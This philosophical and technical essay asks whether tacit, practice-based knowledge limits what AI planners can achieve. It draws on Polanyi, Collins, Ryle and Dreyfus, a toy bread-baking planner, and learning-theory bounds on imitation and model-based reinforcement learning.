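# Does tacit, practice-based knowledge limit what an AI planner can achieve?

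## What tacit knowledge is and how it could limit a planner

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot fully state. A master baker presses a thumb into dough and knows that it needs ten more minutes. She may explain that it feels slack, but a novice relying on that description will probably still spoil the next batch. Explicit knowledge is what a person can state in words, formulas or diagrams that another person can act on, such as the oven temperature or the weight of the salt.

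The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. Later writers have used his idea to argue about the limits of machines, including planners. A planner is a system that has a goal, predicts the results of its possible actions, and chooses among the actions based on those predictions. It can use only knowledge that somebody has given it or that it can acquire. If nobody can pass on part of what the baker knows, she may be able to reach goals that a planner cannot. The strength of this argument depends largely on how strictly one reads "cannot", both in the definition of tacit knowledge and in the conclusion about planners.

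### Knowing and telling

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi started from the claim that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can pick out a face among a million others, but usually can't say how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical article on later work in the field, argues that the claim is ambiguous. It could mean that a person cannot put all of the knowledge into words at any one moment, or that nobody ever could.

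Polanyi's other writings partly clarify what he meant by "cannot tell". In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), in a passage quoted in LSE's *A Toolkit for Travelling Facts*, he described skilled performers as following rules that they do not know as rules. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he answered two objections. The first is that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill. He agreed, but pointed out that the performer had the skill before the study and could not have told us what it found. He also thought such studies were incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the fragments must still discover the knack of coordinating them. The second objection is that people do teach skills, so they must be able to convey them. Polanyi replied that teaching relies on the pupil's own intelligent effort to fill a gap in the instructions, and that what the pupil discovers this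 way is what the teacher could not tell. His "cannot tell" is therefore mainly about what one person can say to another, and he allowed that we might find out how a swimmer stays afloat.

Philosophers often discuss the same cases under the heading of know-how, the ability to do something as opposed to knowing facts about it. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, compared people who use a concept well but cannot give its rules to people who know their way around their own parish but could not draw a map of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of a swimming instructor who points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner that this is a way to swim. The beginner believes it and now knows a fact about how to swim, but might still drown. Ryle concluded that know-how is a distinct kind of knowledge. This was the standard view for a long time, but over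 the last two decades several philosophers have argued that know-how is knowledge of facts, grasped in a specially practical way. On either view, know-how is different from tacit knowledge, because someone who can do long division has know-how and can also write out every step.

Empirical researchers have used the term even more broadly. Gourlay, in *‘Tacit knowledge’*, counted eight different uses in their work. Some cases involve knowledge that nobody had put into words. A lime-kiln operator, for instance, broke off an interview because the kiln did not sound right, but could not, or would not, say what he had heard. In other cases, experts learned something explicitly and then stopped noticing it. Typists, for example, once had to learn where each key is, and doctors who diagnose at a glance can return to the biomedical reasoning of their training when a case is difficult. The difference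 matters a good deal for a machine, because whatever an expert first learned from a textbook is still available in the textbook. Gourlay puts the baker's ability to make tasty bread in the group where people cannot explain what they do.

### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorted tacit knowledge by the reason why it has not become explicit.

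Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people happen not to have said. They may be keeping a secret, or it may not occur to them that the listener needs telling. Collins found much of this among scientists who were trying to copy a new type of laser in the 1970s. None succeeded from written sources alone, and those who succeeded had talked with people who already had a working one.

Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collins attributes the difficulty of stating it more to people than to the task. Skilled typists slow down when they pay attention to the keys, but a machine could keep up with any of them by following explicit rules.

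Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and its members learn it by living in that community. Cycling in traffic requires it as well as balance. Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge* quotes Collins's description of how a cyclist at a busy junction must make eye contact with drivers in just the right way, and how the conventions differ between Amsterdam, Rome and Delhi. People pick up this kind of tacit knowledge more easily than the other two because they start in infancy.

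In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that they cannot do this with collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee". He means that no series of small steps from present science leads there. He adds that this is not a prophecy, and that some genius may explain the social tomorrow. He also warns against treating a whole craft as one kind of tacit knowledge, since most skills mix all three. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, does not accept that the collective kind exists. He argues that a social account of how people understand one another can explain the same things without anything collective in it.

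Collins defines explicit knowledge more broadly than the opening paragraph does, because he counts building a machine that does a task as one way of making the knowledge explicit. A robot that baked well would therefore make the baker's knowledge explicit, even if no baker or engineer could state what its program had learned. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that a typist's knowledge does not become less tacit because a machine somewhere else can type. The narrower definition, that explicit knowledge is what someone can state, avoids this objection. Under that definition, a machine could do what the baker does while the knowledge stays tacit.

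### A planner that bakes bread

Suppose a planner's goal is to make a good loaf. It describes the state of the dough with three numbers: temperature, water content, and elasticity from 0 (slack) to 1 (tight). Its three actions are to knead the dough for five minutes, rest it for fifteen, or bake it. Its world model is the part that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. In this simple, invented case, the model predicts that kneading raises elasticity by 0.2 and temperature by 1 °C, that resting lowers elasticity by 0.1 and temperature by 1 °C, and that neither changes the water content. A loaf counts as good if the dough goes into the oven with an elasticity between 0.55 and 0.65, a temperature of at most 25 °C, and 65 parts of water to 100 of flour.

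The dough starts at 24 °C, with the right amount of water and an elasticity of 0.3. The planner predicts the results of possible sequences of actions, starting with the shortest. Baking at once would fail. One round of kneading would raise the elasticity to 0.5, which is still too slack, and two rounds would leave the dough too tight at 0.7 and too warm at 26 °C. Two rounds and a rest would bring it to 0.6 and 25 °C, so the planner chooses to knead twice, rest the dough, and then bake it.

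If *f* is the world model and *s*₀ the starting state, the planner looks for actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ such that repeatedly applying *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ₊₁) leads to a state from which baking meets the goal. With two possible actions at each step before baking, there are 2ⁿ sequences of length *n*. That is eight sequences of length three and about a million of length twenty, so a planner for a longer job has to search selectively.

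The arithmetic needs no baking skill, but the work around it does in four places. The first is perceiving the state of the dough. A thermometer measures the temperature and a kitchen scale measures the water, but the baker judges elasticity with her thumb. Polanyi would have called what she recognises a physiognomy, a characteristic appearance that people know without being able to list its features. He thought that doctors at the bedside and taxonomists classifying insects also learn by practice what they could not learn from books. If nobody can say what the baker detects with her thumb, the planner may have no number to start from.

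A planner also has to predict what an action will do. In the toy world model, the order of the steps makes no difference, so rest, knead, knead ends in the same state as knead, knead, rest. A baker knows that resting dough before kneading has a different effect from resting it afterward, and that the same five minutes of work can give a different result with a new sack of flour. She allows for this when she decides what to do next, but she may be unable to write the correction down.

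Carrying out the movement is another separate matter. The single instruction "knead" requires a few hundred pushes, folds and turns, and the baker adjusts each one to how the dough gave under the last. Polanyi's account of skill fits this part of the toy case most closely. On his account, the performer relies on muscular acts that she cannot name, and her performance would break down if she turned her whole attention to them.

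The last place tacit knowledge could limit a planner is in judging the result. The planner stops when its numbers fall inside a range, but somebody had to choose that range, and a loaf that falls within it may still be one no customer wants. Collins analysed the master baker's work in an appendix to his 2010 book and concluded that machines could take over much of it, but not the judgement of how far a finished loaf may vary and still be acceptable. He classes that judgement as collective tacit knowledge.

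### The argument

The case for a limit on planners runs as follows.

1. Experts have knowledge that they cannot state.
2. A planner can use only what somebody has stated to it.
3. Some goals require the knowledge that experts cannot state.
4. Therefore those goals are out of a planner's reach.

The conclusion follows as long as the words keep the same meaning throughout. If the baker merely cannot state her knowledge today, the goal is out of reach today but may not be next year. "Require" has to mean that there is no other way to reach the goal, not just that people always reach it that way. In a milder form of premise 2, a planner can use only what somebody has given it or what it can acquire. Hardly anyone would dispute that, but the argument then needs another premise, that a planner cannot acquire tacit knowledge except by being told.

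Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, defends the conclusion at full strength. Drawing on Polanyi, he argues that people never fully know the rules of their own higher activities, and that AI models will therefore fall far short if they rest on "a purely rational and discursive conception of human knowledge". This argument applies to machines for which premise 2 is true. Smith makes a separate argument about machines that learn from data. He holds that tasks such as settling a dispute or minding children in an unfamiliar home involve predicting complex systems, and that nobody can collect data representative of how such systems will behave.

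Smith's position is an example of the strong limit, the claim that tacit knowledge makes some goals impossible for any planner to achieve. The weak limit is the claim that tacit knowledge only adds to the time, cost or practice a planner needs to achieve those goals. In the bakery, the strong limit would mean that no planner could ever bake loaves that the baker would accept as her own, whatever its sensors and however long it practised. If only the weak limit holds, a planner could spoil, say, ten thousand loaves and then bake ones she would accept.

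The two claims call for different evidence. If even one planner reaches a goal, the strong limit is false for that goal, though a defender can always name another goal. Even a long record of failure is consistent with both claims. The weak limit is a matter of quantity, so the useful evidence is a count of loaves, hours or money. The weak limit can also be severe. If the practice costs too much, nobody will pay for it, and the goal goes unreached even though it is possible.

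There are three possible objections to the strong limit. The first two deny premise 2. First, a planner might learn the skill from examples, as human apprentices do. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi’s Terminology* quotes Polanyi's remark that an apprentice who watches and copies the master picks up even rules that the master does not explicitly know. The machine counterpart is imitation learning, in which a system learns a policy (a mapping from what it observes to what it does) from records of an expert's actions. For the baker, these might be films of her hands and pressure readings. Second, a planner might use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial with a score for the results. It would bake, receive a mark for each loaf and adjust, though somebody or something would still have to give the marks. The third objection denies premise 3, since the planner might reach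 the goal by a route that does not need the skill. A factory that buys uniform flour and keeps its rooms at one temperature has less need for anyone to test the dough with a thumb, and a home bread machine does the kneading mechanically.

Different kinds of evidence test different parts of the argument. Experiments on what experts can put into words bear on premise 1, as do cases in which one group tried to pass a skill to another. For premise 2, learning theory can show whether a program could acquire from examples a skill that nobody can write down, and game programs, robots and language models show how far any program has done so. (A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, usually with further training to answer questions and carry out tasks.) Programs that engineers wrote from experts' rules show what happens where premise 2 holds. Cases in which a machine matched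 the expert by other means test premise 3. Labour data and forecasts seldom isolate a single premise, but they bear on how large the weak limit is. Philosophical argument bears mostly on the "cannot" of premise 1, because no experiment on today's bakers can settle what somebody might one day be able to state.

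## The philosophical arguments for and against the limit

Most arguments for a limit were first made about people, or about programs that follow written rules. They tend to establish that a skilled person does not work from statements. To apply to AI planners, they also need the premise that a machine has only statements to work from, and most replies dispute that premise.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, used a regress argument against what he called the prevailing doctrine. This doctrine holds that a practical activity counts as intelligent only because the person also considers propositions about it, such as rules or recipes.

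1. Suppose that nobody acts with skill without first consulting a rule for the action.
2. Applying a rule to the case at hand is also something that people do well or badly.
3. To apply it well, they must first consult another rule, about how to apply the first.
4. The same holds for that rule, and so on without end, so nobody could ever start.

Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, makes a regress argument using assembly instructions. Someone who reads that a screw goes into a hole has to know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If that always took more instructions, the instructions would never end and no one could start the task. People do start, so at least some skills must work without guidance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, this is what Ryle meant by saying that know-how is logically prior to knowing facts, where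 "knowing facts" meant considering instructions in order to guide what one does.

The regress shows that the instruction "knead" is useless to a machine that has no ability to knead. But a machine can have that ability without consulting a rule. When a processor receives an instruction to add two numbers, its circuits produce the sum without looking up how to add. The regress stops there, much as it stops in the baker's nerves and muscles. Ryle's argument therefore counts against premise 2 of the case for a limit, that a planner can use only what somebody has stated to it, because no machine could run on statements alone. The regress does not settle which abilities engineers can build in or a program can learn.

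Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, reject the regress. They point out that it needs two claims to be true at once: that using factual knowledge always involves considering a proposition, and that considering a proposition is an action that takes know-how. A woman who turns a doorknob uses her knowledge that turning it will open the door, but she does not stop to think so. If she still counts as considering the proposition, then considering is not a deliberate action and takes no know-how, so the regress never begins. If considering means deliberate thought, she did none, and the first claim is false. In their view, knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for oneself to ride, and grasping this fact in a practical manner. Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, also questions whether know-how and factual knowledge are two types of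 knowledge. The Stanford supplement includes a reply on Ryle's behalf, that his opponents beg the question if they start from mental states of grasping propositions.

This dispute matters less for a planner than one might expect. Even if know-how is factual knowledge, telling the planner the fact would not necessarily give it the skill, since the beginner at the swimming lesson had the fact and could still drown. Stanley and Williamson attribute the difference between the beginner and a swimmer to how each grasps the fact. Their account gives no reason to think that the swimmer's grasp is easier to pass on in words, or that a machine could not have it.

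### Polanyi's bicycle rule

Polanyi gave an example of a rule that is correct but does not help a cyclist keep her balance. She balances by steering into a series of curves, and for a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of each one is inversely proportional to the square of her speed.

A short derivation shows where the rule comes from. Treat the rider and bicycle as one rigid mass that leans at an angle *θ* from upright while it moves at speed *v* round a curve of radius *r*. Gravity tips it over with an effect proportional to *g* sin *θ*, and the turn pushes it upright with an effect proportional to (*v*²/*r*) cos *θ*. The two cancel when

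1/*r* = *g* tan *θ* / *v*²

where 1/*r* is the curvature and *g* is 9.81 m/s². A cyclist who leans by 5° at 3 metres per second has to steer round a circle with a radius of about 10.5 metres. At twice the speed the radius is four times as large, about 42 metres. This curve only stops her from falling further. To come upright she has to turn somewhat more sharply, and the formula does not give the amount.

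Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, gives two reasons why the rule is of little use to a rider. It omits many other things that she has to take into account without knowing that she does. And a rule guides action only once the person has absorbed it so thoroughly that she no longer thinks of it. The second reason rests on Polanyi's distinction between focal and subsidiary awareness. A man driving in a nail has focal awareness of the nail and subsidiary awareness of the feel of the hammer in his palm, which he relies on without attending to it. Polanyi held that a person cannot have both kinds of awareness of the same thing at once, which is why a pianist who starts watching her fingers plays clumsily.

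Tsoukas also takes a more general argument from Polanyi, that applying any formula requires some personal judgement. A traveller with a map has to work out where on it she is. Similarly, somebody using Newton's laws to predict a planet's position has to take readings from instruments, put them into the formula, and decide whether a gap between prediction and observation matters.

The point about attention concerns people. Collins thinks riders cannot use the physics because they cannot calculate fast enough, but a machine can. A controller that measures lean and speed a hundred times a second can put the numbers straight into the formula and turn the handlebars, and engineers have built robots that ride bicycles. The map argument is stronger, because somebody has to choose the sensors, calibrate them and decide what the controller should do on ice. Engineers can do much of this before the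 ride, however, and the machine then matches its readings to the formula without them. In conditions the engineers did not foresee, the planner would have to detect that its predictions are wrong and correct its world model. Tsoukas holds that only a human agent can do such work, but his examples show that the work is necessary, not that a machine cannot do it.

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer memory with something like the pianist's trouble. The memory consists of linked records, and different items sometimes land on the same address. If the system repairs every collision, a user can trace each path through the records exactly, but no path ranks above another. If it tolerates the collisions, a confidence score emerges that favours direct paths over roundabout ones, although nothing in the system states that preference. Repairing the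 collisions to inspect the ranking therefore destroys it. Chuma and colleagues distinguish this kind of tacitness from the ordinary kind, which a well-chosen question can bring out. They do not claim that their memory knows anything in Polanyi's sense, but the example still shows that ordinary circuitry can hold a structure that vanishes under inspection.

### Experts, plans and searches

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised artificial intelligence from the 1960s onward, argued that experts no longer follow rules at all. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described five stages from novice to expert. A novice driver changes gear at a speed her instructor has specified. With some practice she also listens to the engine, and later she picks out what matters in traffic and plans for it. Eventually she sees what to do and does it without weighing alternatives. If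 asked for her rules, she has to go back to the ones she learned as a novice, so a program that runs on them will perform like a learner. Dreyfus drew the same conclusion about chess programs.

If this account of experts is right, it explains why interviewing them is a poor way to build a program. It does not apply to a program that learns from examples, since nobody asks the expert for rules. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus accepted that neural networks avoid his objection to rules, but he doubted that they would generalise from examples as people do without something like a human body and human needs. There is some basis for this doubt. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark found on all the horse pictures. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the fault did not show in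 the classifier's scores. Researchers found it by looking inside the model, and using pictures without the watermark would be the obvious remedy. A planner that learns the baker's craft from films may well pick up similar false cues, and finding and removing them takes extra work.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, challenged AI planning more directly. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she argued that people use plans as resources when they act, but that plans do not determine what they do. In her example, a canoeist above a set of rapids may plan to keep left, pass between two rocks and then work his way back to the right. Once he is in the current, he responds to the water with whatever skill he has. The plan helps by putting him in a good position to use that skill. On Suchman's account, a program that treats a plan as a full specification of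 the action is based on a mistaken idea of what plans are for.

This is a serious objection to a planner that computes a sequence of steps and carries it out without checking the results. The bread planner in the toy example would fail this way with a new sack of flour. It could instead measure the dough after each round of kneading and replan. It could also leave the pushes and folds to a learned policy and plan only when to knead, rest or bake. That design fits Suchman's description of the canoeist fairly well. Her argument then amounts to a requirement that the planner learn a good policy.

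Polanyi also found tacit knowledge in the search for a solution, before any plan exists. He started from a paradox in Plato's *Meno* that searching is either unnecessary, because you already know what you are looking for, or futile, because you would not recognise it if you found it. According to Chuma and colleagues, he answered that seeing a problem already takes a tacit foreknowledge of what will solve it. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon replied that a searcher needs only a generator that produces candidates and a test that recognises a solution. The bread planner works this way, listing sequences and checking each against the required range.

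Simon also expected rules of thumb, which people can state, to guide the generator through spaces too large to search in full. Chuma and colleagues argue that this half of his reply has held up less well. In systems from AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, to AlphaProof, which proves theorems, a learned network proposes candidates and an exact checker accepts or rejects them. Nobody can state how the network selects its proposals. Chuma and colleagues conclude that the tacit component has moved into the learned weights. If so, these systems are evidence that a planner can use guidance no one can put into words. But they also depend on an exact test, and the baker has no such test for whether customers will like a loaf.

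### Judgement that lives in conversation

Collins's argument about society starts from a difference between two sorts of action. A salute is made with the same movement each time, but the right way to greet someone changes with the company, and a greeting that suits one occasion may come across on another as a joke, an insult or a sign of madness. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, call actions like greeting polimorphic. Performing them takes collective tacit knowledge, and Collins argues that a machine which has not lived in the society cannot know which form is right.

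Collins and Thorne apply this to a case from physics. Collins had sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a physics professor's paper that radically criticised the standard type of detector. They found it professionally written but decided not to follow it up. Among their reasons were that they had never heard of the author or the journal, that the journal and the paper kept citing the same few people, and that attacks on relativity were out of date. Collins and Thorne regard nearly all these judgements as tacit. Physicists learn to make them during an apprenticeship, mostly by talking in small groups whose members trust one another, whereas language models have access only to what people write down. Statistics over written text would not be a safe substitute, because little has been written about a new idea at first. Physicists do sometimes consider a wild idea, especially from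 someone they respect.

Some of the reasons look less tacit than Collins and Thorne suggest. A database search can establish whether an author has a record in the field, though it is harder to write down how much weight that record should carry. They themselves expect models to learn from speech soon, if they do not already, and can imagine a model joining a group of physicists and picking up the group's understanding as Collins did over 45 years. Like Collins, the model would still lack a prior apprenticeship in physics as a whole. Collins and Thorne also warn that speech would be a dangerous source without the boundaries that expert groups maintain. These obstacles make the knowledge harder to acquire, but they do not show that a machine could not hold it.

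In April 2025, Collins and Thorne also ran a test with a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant picks one of three boxes, one holding a car and two holding goats. The host then opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. Collins and Thorne set the game among the survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 language models advised switching, while all ten people whose answers were counted raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have the goat.

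The human result is a little too clean, because Collins and Thorne set aside four of the 14 replies they received. Two of those four people gave an answer without a reason and may not have thought of the goat's value at all. Even so, at least ten of the 14 people did, compared with none of the 20 models. It is less clear that the models lacked knowledge that can't be put into words. The people stated the missing consideration in a sentence, so it was at most relational tacit knowledge, which nobody had thought to mention. Collins and Thorne predict that models will get the puzzle right within a year or two of its publication, because people will have discussed it in writing by then. They give the same explanation for why ChatGPT failed a version with glass doors in 2023 but later succeeded. Collins then tried a version in which the goats leave droppings on the way into the boxes. ChatGPT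 got that right too, and Collins and Thorne say that how it did so remains a puzzle.

On their model, new problems will always arise that people have not yet written about, and machines will at first fail at them. This lag puts no particular goal permanently out of reach, but it would constantly affect a planner that must act at the forefront of a field.

In a companion paper, *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) give evidence on both sides. They asked a panel of models to write up an impossible discovery, a collision between a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of ten. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star cannot be so heavy, and none noticed that the detector could not pick up such a signal. The limit on a neutron star's mass is in the published literature, so a lack of access to physicists' conversation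 cannot explain why most models missed it. Two physicists gave an unmodified ChatGPT between six and ten marks out of ten on five questions about the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. It did not endorse the fringe theories that the questions invited. Collins and colleagues would expect that, since mainstream writing dominates on settled questions, but it does mean that much of the experts' judgement about what to ignore ends up in text.

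Smith extends the limit to every conversation. He counts conversations as complex systems because nobody can collect representative data on how one remark follows another. Yet he also lists producing and interpreting language among the tasks at which AI has already succeeded. Both claims can be true only if success does not require representative data. People also manage without such data. A babysitter in an unfamiliar home has no data on how evenings there usually go, but can predict well enough to take the next step and then look again.

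### Skill inside a trained network

All of these replies depend on the idea that a network can hold a skill nobody has stated. In *Polanyi's Revenge*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati (2021) treats this as established for perception. Early AI did well at tasks for which people had explicit knowledge, such as chess, and badly at recognising faces and voices, for which they had none. Then the internet supplied large numbers of labelled examples, and programs learned the patterns from these.

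Kambhampati complains that the field then went too far. Researchers taught a program to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples when they could have given it the rules. Companies turn their standard procedures into data so that a system can learn the procedures from the data. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to read the company's procedures and insists on working them out by observation. This wastes effort and makes errors harder to catch. For example, surgical skin markings next to harmless moles misled a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma. These problems come from neglecting what people can put into words. The lesson for the baker's planner would be to take the oven temperature from the recipe and use the practice loaves to learn the feel of the dough.

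It is one thing for a network to behave as if it had some knowledge and another for the knowledge to be in there. Budding takes up this question using a definition of tacit knowledge by the philosopher Martin Davies. On his definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if no explicit statement of the rule exists inside it but a structure corresponding to the rule causes its behaviour. Davies set three conditions:

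- The inputs and outputs must mean something (semantic description).
- Inputs that share a meaning must go through one common internal mechanism (causal systematicity).
- Those inputs must have some property in common that sends them to that mechanism (syntactic structure).

A network that had separately memorised the answer to each sentence about the Eiffel Tower would fail the second condition, even if all its answers were right.

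Davies thought neural networks fail the third. A network represents "coffee" by one pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and by a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee", so no single property is common to both. Budding replies that the patterns need not be identical. Language models place inputs with similar meanings close together in a high-dimensional space, and this closeness can be enough for the model to process them in the same way.

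For causal systematicity, Budding relies on experiments by Meng and colleagues (2022). They disrupted a model's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to find which parts brought the answer back. They then edited the weights in those parts so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. Its output also changed to describe passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower, which would not have happened if the edit had altered only one memorised sentence. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. In *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, an interview with her university's news site, Cursor, she grants that tacit knowledge of this kind is a limited form of knowledge.

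The Eiffel Tower example also differs considerably from that of the baker's thumb. The tower's location is very easy to state, and it is tacit here only because the model contains no sentence that records it. Budding's argument supports only the claim that knowledge can guide a machine's behaviour without existing in it as a statement. That is enough to undermine premise 2, but it does not establish whether a network can learn a particular craft.

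### Hard to write down, or impossible

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that the structure of language and if-then rules prevents people from stating their skills. In his view, both are discrete, so they cannot capture variables that shape one another continuously. The usual explanation, which Cheng attributes to Collins among others, is that there are too many conditions to list or that people are too slow to use the rules. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used before, which depended on the angle of his wrist. Dreyfus similarly described skill as a continuous coupling between body and world.

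Cheng's argument might hold if explicit knowledge meant only if-then rules in words. But people also state knowledge in formulas, and the bicycle formula relates three continuous quantities. Even a list of discrete rules can approximate the formula as closely as anyone likes. A table that gives the right curvature for every tenth of a degree of lean from −10° to 10°, and every tenth of a metre per second from 1 to 10, has 201 × 91 = 18,291 entries, and a controller could steer by it. With ten variables at a hundred values each, the table would need 10²⁰ entries, which nobody could write, but that is a problem of quantity. Cheng comes close to admitting this when he says that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every case and that the obstacle is only practical, though he later calls the task impossible in principle.

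Cheng's main argument has a similar gap. He starts by supposing that people could fully explain a language model with readable rules. Those rules would amount to an expert system, a program built from experts' if-then rules. Expert systems are weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such rules exist. But the historical record covers only the expert systems that engineers managed to write in the 1980s and after, so it cannot show what a vastly longer set of rules, taken from a trained model, could do.

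Even if Cheng is right, his argument doesn't support the strong limit. His conclusion concerns what people can read out of a skilled system, and he says that machines can acquire the skill. Language models do it by training on text, and robots by imitation and reinforcement learning, which he compares to an apprentice's long practice under a master. If anything, the argument implies that a planner has to practise because nobody can tell it what to do, which is a reason to expect the weak limit.

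Budding distinguishes two reasons knowledge may be tacit. An observer may need special tools and a lot of interpretation to identify it, or it may be impossible to describe even in principle. Cheng claims the second, but his evidence fits the first equally well. Some of what experts leave unsaid can clearly be described. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a language model put into words the tacit knowledge behind experts' replies to students' mistakes, and responses based on its version were at least as good as those based on what the experts had written.

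### Practices in place of goals

Grietzer's argument in The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026) can look like another case for a limit, because it too sets practice against goal-directed planning. He argues that rational people do not have goals and that rational AIs should not have them either. In his view, an action is rational because of its place in a practice, a network of actions and standards that develops itself over time. For example, a mathematician tries to do excellent mathematics, which tends to lead to more excellent mathematics. Grietzer doubts that one can separate the means from the end in such work, and he quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on an "undefinable sense" that a piece of mathematics is on to something.

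Grietzer's thesis is about what rationality is and what AI systems ought to value. He allows that agents which optimise for a goal may be a natural kind of agent, but he worries that they would fit badly with human interests. He also proposes building AI systems that take part in practices, so he can hardly think machines are incapable of it. A planner might be irrational by his standard and still succeed at a practical task such as baking a loaf.

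Grietzer's essay does bear on the choice of goal, because he thinks it nearly impossible to translate what people care about into a score that such an optimiser could use. If Tao's sense of good mathematics, or the baker's sense of a good loaf, is hard to turn into a score, a planner may skilfully pursue the wrong goal. Someone would then have to keep judging its results, or the planner would have to learn the standard from people who already apply it.

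## What learning theory says about skills nobody can write down

The argument that tacit knowledge limits an AI planner assumes that the planner can learn a skill only by being told how. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a program can perform after a given amount of data, has theorems about programs that learn skills in other ways. Each theorem holds only under certain conditions, and a craft like baking may not meet all of them.

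### A skill as a policy

We can treat the baker's kneading as a policy π\*, a function that takes the state of the dough *s* and returns her next action *a*. The state might be a grid of pressure readings from under her palms, and the action might be the direction and force of her next push. She can't write down the function, but every push is an example of it, and sensors can record thousands of pairs (*s*, *a*) in a morning.

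A neural network is a formula with a large number of adjustable weights. To fit one to the record, a program feeds in the readings from one moment and compares the push the network produces with the push the baker made. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the difference. After many passes through the record, the network's pushes come close to hers without anyone having written a rule. For readings that lie between recorded ones, it tends to produce a push in between.

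Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate a standard result about how much data this takes. Suppose the program has records of *n* kneading sessions and chooses from a finite set of |Π| candidate policies that includes the baker's own. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy differs from hers in at most a fraction log(|Π|/δ)/*n* of the moments, up to a constant factor. If the number of candidates is the same, this guarantee is the same for a one-line rule as for a skill that nobody has ever put into words.

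This contradicts premise 2, that a planner can use only what somebody has stated to it, but only if the baker's policy is among the candidates. If she also listens to the dough slapping the table and no microphone records the sound, no function of the pressure readings will match what she does. The problem of perception therefore remains, but it is a problem of whether the sensors record what she perceives.

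### Errors in the world model

A planner can also learn a world model and use it to choose actions. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the simulation lemma, which limits how much error a faulty model can cause in the planner's forecasts. Suppose a world has *N* possible states and a task takes *T* steps, with a total score of at most *G*. If every probability and score in the model is within about (η/(*NTG*))² of its true value, the model's forecast of a policy's total score will be within η of the truth.

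Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version with explicit constants for a task in which each step scores between 0 and 1. Let *b* be the model's largest error about the score of a step. Let *d* be its largest error about the next state, which we get by adding up the differences between the predicted and true probabilities of all possible next states. The forecast of the total score is then wrong by at most

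*bT* + *dT*(*T* − 1)/4

Suppose kneading takes 100 pushes and the model predicts the scores perfectly but puts 0.001 of the probability on the wrong next state. Then *d* = 0.002, because the misplaced probability counts both where it is missing and where it was wrongly added. The forecast can be off by up to 0.002 × 100 × 99/4 = 4.95 points out of 100. The bound grows with the square of *T* because an early error affects everything after it. After *t* pushes, the chance that the real dough has diverged from the predicted dough is at most about 0.001 × *t*, and every score from then on may be wrong. Adding these chances for *t* = 0 to 99 gives 4.95.

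A planner that relies on the model can lose up to 9.9 points, because it might underrate the best policy by 4.95 points and overrate the one it picks by 4.95.

Lobel and Parr also prove a tighter bound. It lowers 4.95 only to 4.79, but the improvement is much larger for a poor model. If a tenth of the probability is in the wrong place, the older bound on the error is 495 points, on a task with only 100 at stake, and the tighter bound is 90. In the worst case, then, a model that is 90% right about each push is nearly useless for planning a hundred pushes.

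Kearns and Singh also showed how a planner could learn a good enough model without an expert. In an unfamiliar state, their algorithm tries whichever action it has tried least there. Once it has tried each action often enough, the state counts as known. From a known state, the algorithm looks for a policy that scores well without leaving the known states. They prove that if there is none, some policy has a fair chance of reaching an unknown state, and the algorithm follows that policy to learn more. With high probability it gets close to the best possible score, and the number of actions it needs is polynomial in *N*, *T* and the required accuracy.

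That polynomial can be enormous. The number of visits before a state counts as known grows with the fourth power of *NTG*/η, so doubling the number of states multiplies the visits needed for each one by at least 16. Dough described by just three numbers, with a hundred possible values each, has a million states. Kearns and Singh warn that their results do not cover very large state spaces, or worlds whose state the learner can't observe. A network that generalises from one state to similar ones may need far less practice, but their theorem does not guarantee this. For a planner that can observe the dough, the theorem supports a weak limit, though the amount of practice needed could still be impractical.

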